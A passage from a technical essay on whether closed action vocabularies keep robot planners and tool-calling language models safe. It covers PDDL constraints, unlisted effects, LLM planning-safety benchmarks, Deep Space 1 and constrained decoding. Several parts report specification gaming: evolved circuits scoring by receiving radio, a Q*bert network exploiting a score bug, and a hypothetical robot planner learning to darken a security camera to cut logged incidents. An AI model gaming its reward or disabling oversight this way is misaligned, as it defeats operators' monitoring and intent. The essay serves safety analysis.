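| The robot damages a box by throwing it | Write no schema for throwing | Impossible until the model has a fact for damage |

Omitting an act requires little of the author. Someone who has never thought about damaged boxes still keeps the planner from throwing them by not writing a schema for throwing. But omission removes the act from every situation, including those in which it is harmless. A constraint removes only the plans that cause the harm, though the author has to think of the harm, represent it, and list it as an effect of every act that can cause it. If the author leaves the camera effect out of switch-off, dont-disturb(camera-on) holds in every plan, even one that turns off the real camera.

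Like advice, a constraint works only if the planner's builders chose to support it. Planning.wiki, an online guide to PDDL, rates the constraints field as medium for planner support and low for use.

Naming a safeguard carries a risk. Like the rule for camera-dark, the fact camera-on lets somebody make a dark camera the goal and lets the planner find plans for it. A hard constraint removes those plans from the search. Since dont-disturb outranks the goal, the planner finds no plan that turns the camera off, however useful that would be for some other purpose.

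This reply works only while the constraint is hard and stays in force. Under restore, the goal takes priority over the constraint, and the planner turns the camera off in one step. If somebody deletes the constraint but leaves the fact, or uses a planner that ignores constraints, the planner has the concept but no prohibition. Omission is safer in this respect, because deleting a line from the domain file never gives the planner a new act. An author worried about this can put the constraint on a fact that the model needs anyway. For example, requiring o1 to stay powered protects the camera's power supply without adding the camera to the model.

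A hard constraint also forbids only what its wording covers. In the disk example, the planner works around the constraint by copying a file to tape before deleting it, as the author intends. But if camera-on represents only whether the camera has power, an unwanted plan that stacks boxes in front of the lens would also satisfy the constraint.

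## Effects the model leaves out

The last two sections added the camera to the robot's domain model, first through a rule and then as a fact. Without either addition, the plan for bringing b1 to r3 still darkens the camera, but the dark camera is an unlisted effect, something an act does that the domain model does not mention.

No check inside the model can detect the omitted effect, because validators, exhaustive searches and constraints all work from the two files, and neither file includes a camera.

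Adding only half of the missing information makes matters worse. Suppose the author lists camera-on among the starting facts but forgets to change the switch-off schema. Under the frame assumption, camera-on then stays true in the model whatever the robot does, so the set of all states where it is true is a valid certificate that the camera never goes dark. A bug-free checker would accept this proof, but the robot would still darken the camera on its next trip to r3.

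### Indirect effects

An author listing every effect of switching off o1 has no obvious place to stop. The fan stops and the camera goes dark. Then r3 may warm up, and a security firm watching the camera feed may send someone round. The ramification problem is the difficulty of handling such indirect effects. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes them as effects that are not in the description of an act but follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on each other.

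Writing the laws down saves work, because the single law for camera-dark covers every act that cuts power to o1, including acts added later. But the laws conflict with the frame assumption, which would keep the camera on because the definition of switch-off does not mention the camera. Thielscher therefore argues for weakening that assumption and adding a way to block changes that the laws permit but nobody would expect.

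Such changes arise easily. Suppose the camera has its own switch, and is on exactly when o1 has power and that switch is on. At the start, o1 and the camera are off and the camera's switch is on. The robot then switches on o1. The constraint is satisfied if the camera comes on, but also if the camera's switch flips off by itself and the camera stays off. Each outcome involves one change besides the power, so a rule that prefers the fewest changes cannot choose between them.

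*A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) argues that constraints on which states are possible cannot settle such questions, and that a theory of indirect effects needs information about causes. Here, power and the switch determine whether the camera runs, but its running does not affect the switch. PDDL's derived rules also work in one direction, since the planner computes camera-dark from the state of o1 and never the reverse.

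None of these methods can supply a law that nobody wrote. Someone still has to know that the camera depends on o1, and to correct the file if an electrician moves it.

### Accident and aim

The electrician example can also be used to test whether a planner picks an act *for* a certain effect. Suppose someone moves the camera to o2 and nobody edits the files. The planner gets the same input and returns the same plan, which now leaves the camera on. Since moving the camera made no difference to the choice, the planner was not switching off o1 to turn off the camera.

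The same holds for any planner that scores plans only by its model. Two plans that pass through the same model states at the same cost get the same score, even if their real effects differ greatly. Such a planner can cause an unlisted effect but cannot choose an act because of it. However, a person who knows the wiring can seek such an effect by setting the goal that o1 be off, and the planner will plan for that goal with no facts about a camera in its model.

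An accident in this sense need not be rare, and the robot darkens the camera on every delivery to r3.

The argument fails once plans are scored by real outcomes. Suppose the operator tries several plans in the building and keeps those with the fewest incidents logged by the security system. Plans that switch off o1 will tend to win, because the camera then logs nothing. The vocabulary still has 34 acts and the model still leaves out the camera, but moving the camera to o2 would now change which plans win.

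Ordinary tuning can also cause the change. If the operator replaces estimated plan costs with measured delivery times, and a guard stops the robot whenever he sees it on camera, plans that darken the camera become the fastest. The planner may then switch off o1 even for deliveries to r2, which do not require it.

### A radio that nobody asked for

An experiment with electronic circuits is a real case of this. In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. He wanted it to work without the capacitors that normally set the timing. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates in each round, chose how to connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Each candidate ran as a physical circuit,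 and its score came from measuring the output:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{min}}{f_{max}}\left(f_{target} - |f_{target} - f|\right) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ and $f$ are the output's strength and frequency, averaged over 20 samples, $f_{min}$ and $f_{max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, and $k$ is a constant. The term $a$ rewards any strong signal, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, and the search needed something to build on.

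Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The 60 Hz limit in the formula was meant to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, but it did not exclude the PC signals.

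The algorithm could only set switches, and no setting stood for "receive radio". If the PCs had been off, the radio circuits would presumably have lost their scores and the search would have kept others, so this case fails the electrician's test. Other circuits depended on the room in different ways. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Layzell's simulation of the oscillators failed to oscillate, although it included the stray capacitance that he expected in the real circuits. Bird and Layzell argue that whoever writes a simulation limits in advance which interactions a search can find. A search inside a simulator that didn't model radio waves could not have produced a radio. A domain model limits a planner in the same way. A planner that runs only on its model cannot plan to use effects the model leaves out, but it cannot anticipate them either.

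### The Q*bert bug

A video game is much simpler than a laboratory, but its program can also do things its designers never intended. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let every copy play, and combined the best ones, usually 50, into the next network. The copies could only make joystick moves and were selected only by their scores.

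In Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops between platforms, one network finished the first level and then began jumping around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why the game does this. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, so the trick depended on how the game began.

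Another network found a more ordinary trick, which was to jump off the platform when an enemy was right next to it. The enemy followed and died, and the points were enough to win back the lost life, so the network did this repeatedly. A planner with a written description of Q\*bert could have found this trick if the description covered lives, points and how enemies follow, but it could not have found the million points, because nobody would have listed them as an effect of jumping.

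### Language models that can guess the missing effect

A classical planner uses only the information in its files, but a language model may also use general knowledge from its training to fill in an effect that the domain file omits. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called DESPITE to measure how well this works.

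DESPITE has 12,279 tasks for robots, each in two versions. The basic version gives the objects, acts, starting facts and goal. The second version adds a danger counter $d$, which starts at 0, and specifies which acts raise it and under what conditions. If act $a_i$ is one of these, with danger condition $c$ and increment $\delta$, and $s_{i-1}$ is the state before it, then

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta & \text{if } s_{i-1} \models c \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

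The language model receives only the basic version. A validator then checks its plan against both versions and counts the plan as safe if it reaches the goal with $d$ still at 0.

In one example, a robot has to put down a knife, and the starting facts include that a child is near the table. Putting the knife on the table raises the counter, but putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer does not. The model includes the fact about the child but not the effect on the child. This still gives it more relevant information than the storage robot's planner has, since that planner's files don't include a camera.

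In a typical task, a plan takes about five steps, and the safe plan is one step longer than the dangerous one. A classical planner that looks for the shortest plan in the basic version would therefore always leave the knife on the table. In the second version, which lists the danger, classical planning software found a safe plan for every task because Zhang and colleagues discarded the tasks in which it could not.

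They tested 23 models, of which 18 were open-source and five came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The main results cover 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard. These five models gave a workable plan, meaning one that reaches the goal, for more than 90 percent of them:

| Model | Workable plans (%) | Safe share of workable plans (%) | Safe plans, physical dangers (%) | Safe plans, social dangers (%) |
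|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 99.3 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 39.5 |

The last two columns give shares of all tasks of that kind. Social dangers include breaches of privacy and of social norms, such as interrupting a church service to make a delivery.

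Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing on only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but it gave dangerous plans on about 28 percent (28.3 in the paper's abstract, 28.7 in its main text). GPT-5 was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. Zhang and colleagues queried the company models in November 2025. The figures are probably worse than they would be on the full benchmark, because the tasks were chosen for being hard.

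Some of the verdicts are debatable. In one task a robot cleans a television, and the benchmark counts it as dangerous to pour cleaning fluid onto a rag instead of spraying the screen, although the usual advice is to put the fluid on a cloth. People reviewed every task and rejected about a third of those that had passed the automatic checks, but a benchmark this large will still contain some odd labels.

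The 18 open-source models had from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent across models. To compare the models on safety alone, Zhang and colleagues replayed each plan with every precondition forced to be true and counted the plans that triggered no danger. This share ranged only from 38 to 57 percent, so they conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better. But the replay skips acts that the domain does not define, so a plan made up entirely of invented acts would count as safe. This favors weak planners, so safety could rise somewhat more steeply with model size than the results show.

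A long vocabulary may also make a language model's plans less safe, even if every act in it is harmless. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant acts to each of 50 tasks. None of these acts affected the dangers, yet the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still found a workable plan almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points.

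DESPITE tests whether a model avoids unlisted effects, but not whether it seeks them. A model that can work out why a knife should not lie near a child could also choose an action because of an effect the file leaves out. The electrician's test no longer protects anyone in that case, because the plan no longer depends only on the files.

### From symbol to motor

In the model, pick(b1, r1) is a single step, but the robot carries it out by driving up to the box, lowering its arm, closing the gripper and lifting. A separate program, the executive, turns each act in the plan into motor commands. The closure property covers the acts in the plan but not these commands.

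The movements can have unlisted effects, as when the arm knocks b2 off a shelf. They can also bring back the problem of the radio. If engineers train the gripping routine by trial and reward, with the reward based on a pressure sensor in the gripper, the routine may learn to squeeze the sensor against a wall. That search happens inside a single act, and the planner still has the same 34 acts.

NASA's Remote Agent, a program that took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, was divided this way. Its planner scheduled fairly abstract tasks, its executive carried them out, and a third program diagnosed faults. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a task called "MICAS take OPNAV images" (MICAS was the camera, and the images were for navigation). The executive turned this task into a series of snapshots and checked throughout that the camera stayed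 on.

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that when a task failed, the executive could try another method or request a repair from the diagnosis program. The probe could therefore receive commands for which the plan had no step. To guard against improper commands, engineers reviewed records of the executive's actions in the main test scenarios, and software checked those records against the flight rules.

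In the original six-day test scenario, the Remote Agent switched off the camera on the Deep Space 1 probe three times. In March 1999 the probe's managers told the team that they did not want this, because they were concerned about thermal effects. The team wrote a shorter scenario and simulated a fault throughout it in which the camera's switch was stuck in the "on" position. This in effect masked the action of switching the camera off.

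### The fault in flight

The experiment began on May 17. Early the next morning, the engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not stopped the ion engine when it should have. Nayak and colleagues traced the problem to the code that ran the plan, not to the plan itself. Two tasks in that code were each waiting for the other.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The two tasks woke each other by sending signals. One of them checked whether a new signal had come in and, if not, slept until the next one. If a signal came in after the check but before the task was asleep, the task missed it and slept while the other task waited for a signal from it, so neither could continue. The remedy was to put the check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

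The deadlock had not occurred once in thousands of opportunities on the ground, nor in more than 300 hours of system-level tests. Yet in 1997 Havelund and colleagues had used the model checker Spin to find an error of exactly the same form in another part of the executive. The faulty code was written after that analysis ended. After the flight, Havelund's group received the executive's source code without being told where the error was. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines, built a small model of them, and found the deadlock by the end of the weekend.

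A plan validator would not have helped, because the vocabulary included stopping the engine and the plan scheduled it at the right time. A closed vocabulary can keep unwanted acts out of a plan, but it cannot make the executive carry the plan out. Rayman writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the engine was stopped by a back-up command the Remote Agent had sent when it turned the engine on.

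The Remote Agent ran again that Friday with the error still in place, because the managers thought the correction had not been tested enough. This time the two tasks did not block each other. But another program failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent stopped the start-up, and its record of the spacecraft's state became wrong. Nayak and colleagues report that the mismatch was harmless, and the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives.

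## Who writes the vocabulary and how it is checked

When a robot with a closed vocabulary does something nobody wanted, the fault may be in the planner, the domain file or the program that carries out the plan. The promise "this robot can't do that" therefore depends on all three being correct, and different people are responsible for each.

| Claim | Who answers for it | How they can check it | Storage robot |
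|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: plans contain only listed acts | Whoever built the planner or the plan validator | A proof about the program, or a validator that replays each plan | True. No plan contains disable-camera |
| Accuracy: each act does what its description says | The domain author, and the engineers who wrote the executive | Trials in the real building | False. Switching off o1 also darkens the camera |
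| Harmlessness: no sequence of listed acts does harm | The domain author, and whoever writes the problem file | A search of the reachable states | False. Every delivery to r3 darkens the camera |

The builders of a planner can prove membership once for all domain files, but accuracy and harmlessness must be checked for each file. Harmlessness also depends on accuracy, because a search of the reachable states examines the model of the building, not the building itself. A file can become inaccurate without being edited, for example when an electrician rewires a room.

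### A theorem that holds for any planner

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo near the Moon's south pole, with a language model planning its work. In one mission, a power unit has tripped because a module inside it has failed. The inventory record lists a spare, but the spare doesn't work. Other units contain working modules, but those units are live, and pulling a module out of a live unit permanently ruins the connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

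The rover's acts fall into two classes. An act is irreversible if the rover has no sequence of reversible acts that leads back to the earlier state. Only two operations qualify: removing a module from a live unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks in place. A program called the executor stands between the planner and the rover. It marks every fact in the model as true, false or undecided, and it admits an act $a$ by this rule:

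$$\text{admit } a \text{ if } \begin{cases} \text{no fact in } pre(a) \text{ is marked false}, & a \text{ reversible} \\ \text{every fact in } pre(a) \text{ is marked true}, & a \text{ irreversible.} \end{cases}$$

The rover can therefore try a reversible act on a guess, and a wrong guess only wastes time. If an irreversible act has an undecided precondition, the executor first runs whichever set of sensor readings settles it using the fewest resources. Only measurements can change the marks, not the planner's claims or the inventory record.

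Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible act starts with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the record is. The proof is by induction. The marks are correct at the start. Each sensor reading replaces a mark with the true value, and each act changes only the facts in its effect list. If the measurements after an act are inconclusive, the executor marks the affected facts as undecided, which cannot be wrong. So the marks are correct at every step, and an irreversible act can start only when all its preconditions are marked true.

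The test results are consistent with the theorem. The rover took no irreversible act with a false precondition in 21,000 quick simulated trials with correct sensors, nor in 58 runs with full physics. In those 58 runs, the language model proposed 19 irreversible acts with an undecided precondition on its own, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor withheld all 23. Under a looser rule, which allows any act unless a precondition is known to be false, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were mistakes. Six times it tried to put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

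### Where the trust has moved

The theorem needs no assumption about the planner, but it does need several about the world and the model:

- An act changes only the facts in its effect list.
- Facts that can change on their own, such as the state of a breaker, belong to a known set. The rover reads all of them just before each act, and none changes between the reading and the act.
- When a measurement gives a definite answer, the answer is right.
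- The facts that the executor takes as known at the start are true.

The proof assumes that the rover's sensor readings are accurate. Huang and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because engineers can test sensors before launch but cannot verify a neural network in the same way. In their simulated rover, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.7 percent) were wrong. In the quick trials, mistakes appeared only at much higher error rates, in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5 percent of the readings were wrong and in 4 of 1,000 at 10 percent. Those trials drew each error independently, but low sun at the pole could make several readings wrong at once. Huang and colleagues leave that case to later work.

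We now also have to trust the person who wrote the lists of preconditions. The rover needs permission from Earth to remove a live module only because the author made that a precondition. If the author had left it out, the theorem would still hold, and the rover could remove the module without asking. The storage robot has the same problem. Its act switch-off(o1) has one precondition, that o1 has power, which is true whenever the planner wants to use the act. Since switch-on(o1) undoes it, an author who followed the lunar scheme would class switch-off(o1) as reversible, and the executor would allow it on the way to r3.

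Sorting acts by their effects in the model can also go wrong. The model treats picking up and putting down an item as reversible, but in the simulation the rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts at these acts, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. In five of the 58 runs, an item came to rest out of reach and the planner gave up. These runs don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the acts on the irreversible list.

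### Writing the file by hand

Huang and colleagues also measured how much work it takes to keep a hand-written model up to date. They compared their rover with two older kinds of system, one that follows fixed procedures and one that plans in a domain model. For both, people write all the task knowledge before launch. In their original form, both systems failed all seven missions with complications such as a closed radiator shutter or an occupied stand. The team then diagnosed the failures and revised both systems for six of these missions.

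| System | Time spent on revision | Errors corrected along the way | Missions completed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedures | 39 minutes | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Planner with a domain model | 224 minutes | 14 | 6 of 6 |

The comparison is small, and the team that made it had designed the rival method. Still, the work for six missions took nearly four hours and included 14 errors, which suggests that mistakes easily get into a domain model even when the people writing it already know what to add.

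A domain author also knows which problems the file is for, but the file normally leaves this out. Grundke and colleagues observe that people convey it in prose or by unspoken convention. They propose a set of rules that derive a fact "legal" from the starting facts. These rules would catch a robot that starts in two rooms at once. In ordinary PDDL, though, they cannot check the goal, because the goal is not among the starting facts.

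Grundke and colleagues therefore move the goal into the domain file and let each problem fill in the details through its starting facts. For the storage robot, the fixed goal could read:

```
(forall (?b - box ?r - room)
  (imply (wanted-in ?b ?r) (in ?b ?r)))
```

A user then requests the usual delivery by listing (wanted-in b1 r3) among the problem file's starting facts. Nobody can set a goal that o1 be off, because the goal mentions only boxes. The rules for "legal" can also check these requests. For example, a rule in the cave-diving domain could reject every problem without a request for the diver's return, so the diver's life would no longer depend on a convention.

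This limits what people can ask for but not how the planner achieves it, so a delivery to r3 still darkens the camera. The rules also probably cannot settle the harmlessness claim in general. Grundke and colleagues show that, once the objects have an order, such rules can express exactly the properties that a computer can test in polynomial time. Whether some sequence of acts leads to a forbidden state is a PSPACE-complete question, so it is probably not one of these properties.

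### Language models as authors

Writing these files is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. The result can easily be checked for valid PDDL, but it is hard to tell whether it means what the person wanted.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, gave language models a domain file and an English description of a task, and asked them to write the problem file. The dataset has 145,918 descriptions across three standard domains, each paired with a correct file. Two files with different text can pose the same problem, so comparing the text was not enough. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the two graphs match after some renaming of the objects.

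Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL and 94.4 percent had a solution, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The best model in the study, a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained on the task, reached 34.2 percent. A solvable file can still describe the wrong problem. For example, suppose somebody asks the storage robot to bring b1 to r3 and then turn o1 back on, but the language model writes only (in b1 r3) as the goal. A planner finds the four-step plan and a validator approves it, but the camera stays off because the goal doesn't mention o1.

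The models date from 2024, and current ones are likely to do better. Many of the errors were also less serious than a wrong goal. The models kept adding object types, which are common in published versions of these domains, to problems whose domain file had none. Their scores rose a good deal when the researchers ignored these additions.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites these figures as a warning about false assurance, since a checker can correctly approve a plan for the wrong problem. The warning is sound, but the survey applies it to models with wrong preconditions and effects, which *Planetarium* did not test. The problem files in *Planetarium* contain only objects, starting facts and goals, and the domain file came ready-made. (If the domain were the universal one, the problem file would also contain the acts.) The figures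 therefore concern the problem author's share of the harmlessness claim and are little evidence of whether the acts are accurate.

In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two language models write 30 domain files for drones, covering tasks such as delivery, inspection and watering plants. For each domain, the model received a general description, the object types and a description of every act in words. It wrote one schema at a time, and a syntax checker sent errors back for correction. When the model ran out of attempts, the researchers fixed the remaining errors by hand. So people still chose the acts, and the language model supplied their preconditions and effects.

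The researchers also had a hand-written reference domain for each task, which they compared with the generated one in three ways. The executability test checks whether a planner can solve problems in the generated domain. The feasibility test runs the resulting plans in the reference domain. The interpretability test runs reference plans in the generated domain. The table applies the tests to some possible mistakes in a generated storage domain. The hand-written file is the reference, and the goal is to deliver b1 to r3.

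| Mistake in the generated file | Executability | Feasibility | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move lacks the condition about the fan | Pass | Fail, because the plan enters r3 while the fan blows | Pass |
| Switch-off also requires a free hand | Pass | Pass | Fail, because the reference plan picks up b1 first |
| The file has an extra schema, disable-camera | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Switch-off lacks its effect on the camera | Pass | Pass, because the reference lacks it too | Pass |

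The best combination of model and prompt solved 95.2 percent of 270 problems in the generated domains, but Huang, Wu and their colleagues point out that this does not show that a drone could carry out the plans. Interpretability scores were consistently higher than feasibility scores. This would fit a tendency to leave out preconditions, since a file with too few of them accepts nearly every reference plan but also allows plans that fail in practice. For safety this is the worse kind of error, because a missing precondition lets the planner choose an action in states where it should be masked.

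The errors in the last two rows of the table are harder to catch. An extra schema passes as long as no test problem gives the planner a reason to use it, so someone has to compare the list of schemas with the list of acts that people asked for, which is quick. No test against the reference file can find the missing camera effect, because that file omits the effect too.

### Repairing a faulty file

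When an author knows that a file is wrong but not where, test plans can help locate the error. The author collects plans that should work and plans that should fail at a certain step, and a program looks for changes to the preconditions and effects that make every test give the expected result. An existing method finds the smallest such set of changes.

The smallest repair may not be the right one. Suppose a storage domain omits the rule that picking up a box requires a free hand. One test plan, pick(b1, r1), should work. Another, pick(b1, r1) followed by pick(b2, r1), should fail at the second step. Adding hand-free to the preconditions of pick gives both results with one change. So does adding an effect that removes the robot from the room after it picks something up, because the second pick then fails. A person can tell from the names that this second repair is absurd, but the method doesn't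 use names and may return either one. Another test plan that picks up a box and puts it down again would rule out the absurd repair.

Language models can use the names. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared language models with the existing method, which Bercher helped develop, on 12 competition domains. Researchers had planted errors in these domains by adding or removing preconditions and effects at random. The F1 score in the table combines the share of proposed changes that undo a planted error with the share of planted errors that are undone. A perfect score is 1.

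| Method | F1 score | Share of test plans that come out right |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair that satisfies all tests | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2, given only the faulty file | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, given the file and the test plans | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The existing method satisfies every test by construction but undid only 41 percent of the planted errors on average, so a file can pass all its tests with most of its errors still in it. The language models found far more of the errors but failed some of the tests. On a domain based on a card game, the repairs of both models in the table satisfied only 6 percent of the tests. The best F1 score at default settings rose from 0.53 for models released in 2025 to 0.85 for those released in 2026. Some of this gain may come from memorization, because the competition domains are public and the models could have seen the correct versions in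 training.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a conventional program ensure that the chosen repair passes every test. Nobody had built this combination when they proposed it. People would still have to supply the tests, which would include only those forbidden plans that somebody had thought of.

### Learning the acts from recorded runs

Action descriptions can also be learned from a robot's past runs. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) describes how to learn preconditions and effects from logs instead of having someone write them. Someone, perhaps an operator with a remote control, drives the robot through successful runs, and a log records the full state before and after every act. The method was meant for settings where a failed act has severe consequences, such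 as inside a patient's body, where tiny robots could not stop and plan again.

From the log, the program builds a deliberately cautious description of each act $a$. Let $s$ be a recorded state just before $a$ and $s'$ the state just after it. The learned precondition contains every fact that was true before $a$ on all occasions, and the learned effect contains every fact that $a$ was ever seen to make true:

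$$pre_L(a) = \bigcap_{(s,a,s')} s, \qquad \mathit{eff}_L(a) = \bigcup_{(s,a,s')} (s' \setminus s).$$

Suppose the log contains only the four-step delivery of b1 to r3. Before move(r1, r3), the robot was in r1 holding b1, b2 was in r1, b3 in r2 and b4 in r3, o1 was off and o2 was on. All of these become preconditions, so the planner can use the move only in this exact state. If another run shows the robot making the trip with an empty hand, holding b1 is no longer a precondition. Once the other boxes and o2 have varied too, only the two real preconditions remain, that the robot is in r1 and that o1 is off. These are never removed, because the move cannot succeed without them.

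Stern and Juba prove that whenever the learned description allows an act, the act is possible and has exactly the predicted result. The act is possible because the learned preconditions include all the real ones and usually more. The prediction is also correct when the log has missed one of the act's effects. Suppose switching off o1 also turns off the camera, and the log records whether the camera is on. If the operator ever switched off o1 while the camera was on, the log includes the change, and the effect goes into the description. If the camera was off every time, the effect is missing, but "camera off" becomes a learned precondition. The planner can then switch off o1 only when the camera is already off, so the missing effect makes no difference.

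This proves the accuracy claim that the lunar theorem had to assume, provided that the log records every relevant fact in every state and each act has a fixed effect. If the log has no entry for the camera, the learned description leaves the camera out, as the hand-written one did.

The price of caution is that some problems with a solution get no plan. With an empty log, the robot can do nothing at all. Stern and Juba calculated how many runs are enough. Let $|A|$ be the number of acts, $|X|$ the number of state variables and $d$ the largest number of values that a variable can have. Suppose the runs and the new problems come from the same source. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the planner fails on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new problems if the log contains

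$$m \ge \frac{2 \ln d \cdot |A|}{\epsilon} \left( |X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta} \right)$$

runs. The storage robot has 34 acts. Eight variables describe its world: the position of the robot, the positions of the four boxes, the state of the hand and the states of the two outlets. A box can be in three rooms or in the hand, so $d$ is 4. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the formula gives

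$$m \ge \frac{2 \ln 4 \cdot 34}{0.05} \left( 8 + \log_2 1360 \right) \approx 34{,}700.$$

That is a lot of driving for a robot with five kinds of action, but the bound covers the worst case, and much smaller logs may be enough in practice. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of states. Adding a fifth box raises it by about a quarter, to 43,600, but more than triples the number of states.

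The learned vocabulary is closed because it contains only acts that appear in the log. The people who made the recordings therefore write the vocabulary, and they leave out an act by never performing it. But if they delivered anything to r3, the log contains switch-off(o1).

Stern and Juba call a plan "safe" if it is guaranteed to reach its goal without failing, whether or not it does harm. For example, the log might show the operator switching off o1 while the camera was running. If someone then asks for the camera to be off in one of the recorded situations, the planner returns switch-off(o1), and the theorem guarantees that this plan will work.

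## Language models with a fixed list of tools

A language model chooses an act by writing it as text. The chess experiments showed that a list in the prompt does not stop a model from writing something that isn't on it, so other software has to enforce the list. Usually, the model calls tools and the surrounding software runs them. A tool schema gives the tool's name, its parameters and the values each parameter accepts. It resembles an action schema, but has a short English description instead of preconditions and effects.

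Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can refund orders. The customer has five orders, and the shop accepts four reasons:

```
refund
  order:   one of A1, A2, A3, A4, A5
  reason:  one of damaged, late, wrong-item, unwanted
```

Filling the blanks gives 5 × 4 = 20 ground actions, which a reviewer can read in a minute.

### Turning a schema into a filter

The simplest way to enforce the list is to check each call after the model has written it. The software rejects any call that names an unknown tool or an unlisted value, much as a plan validator does. Constrained decoding enforces the list while the model is still writing the call.

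A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compiles tool schemas into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid calls. Before the model picks a token, the program sets the score of every token that would break the grammar to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

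Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, define the filter exactly. Let $L(G)$ be the set of strings that grammar $G$ accepts, and let $x$ be the text so far. The filter allows a token $v$ if

$$\text{there is a string } y \text{ such that } x\,v\,y \in L(G),$$

and it allows the model to stop only if $x$ itself is in $L(G)$. If each name in the refund schema is a single token, the filter works like this:

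| Text so far | Tokens that the filter allows |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | refund( |
| refund( | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 |
| refund(A3 | the comma |
| refund(A3, | damaged, late, wrong-item, unwanted |
| refund(A3, late | the closing bracket |
| refund(A3, late) | none, so the model stops |

The closure property holds for the same reason as it did for planners. The text generated so far is always the beginning of a valid call, and the model can stop only when the call is complete, so every finished call is one of the 20. This argument doesn't depend on the model, so an untrained network with random weights would also produce one of the 20 refunds.

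The filter must check every token in the model's vocabulary at each step, which would be slow if done from scratch. Li and colleagues compute most of the results in advance, or when a grammar state first comes up, and reuse them for tools whose schemas share parts. In their tool-calling tests, the filter slowed the whole system by at most 6 percent.

Most agents also need to write ordinary text between calls. Li and colleagues' program lets the model write freely until it produces the marker that opens a call to a particular tool. The filter then enforces that tool's schema until the call is complete, and the model can write freely again. If the shop shows this ordinary text to the customer, the agent can also act in a way that no schema lists, just as AlphaZero could resign even though it had no slot for resigning.

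### What the filter leaves to the model

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the decoding procedure, not to whether the output ends or means the right thing. The filter will pass refund(A3, late) for an order that arrived on time. It will also pass the same refund twice, because the schema has no precondition that the refund is still unpaid. The shop's own software has to mask the second refund.

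A filter can also turn an invalid tool call into a valid one that nobody intended. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription, the agent's only tools are refund and message, and the grammar requires a call. The model might put 98 percent probability on an unlisted "cancel" and 1 percent on each tool. The filter removes "cancel" and rescales the rest, so the model refunds an order half the time. A designer can avoid this by listing a tool that does nothing or by letting the model reply in ordinary text.

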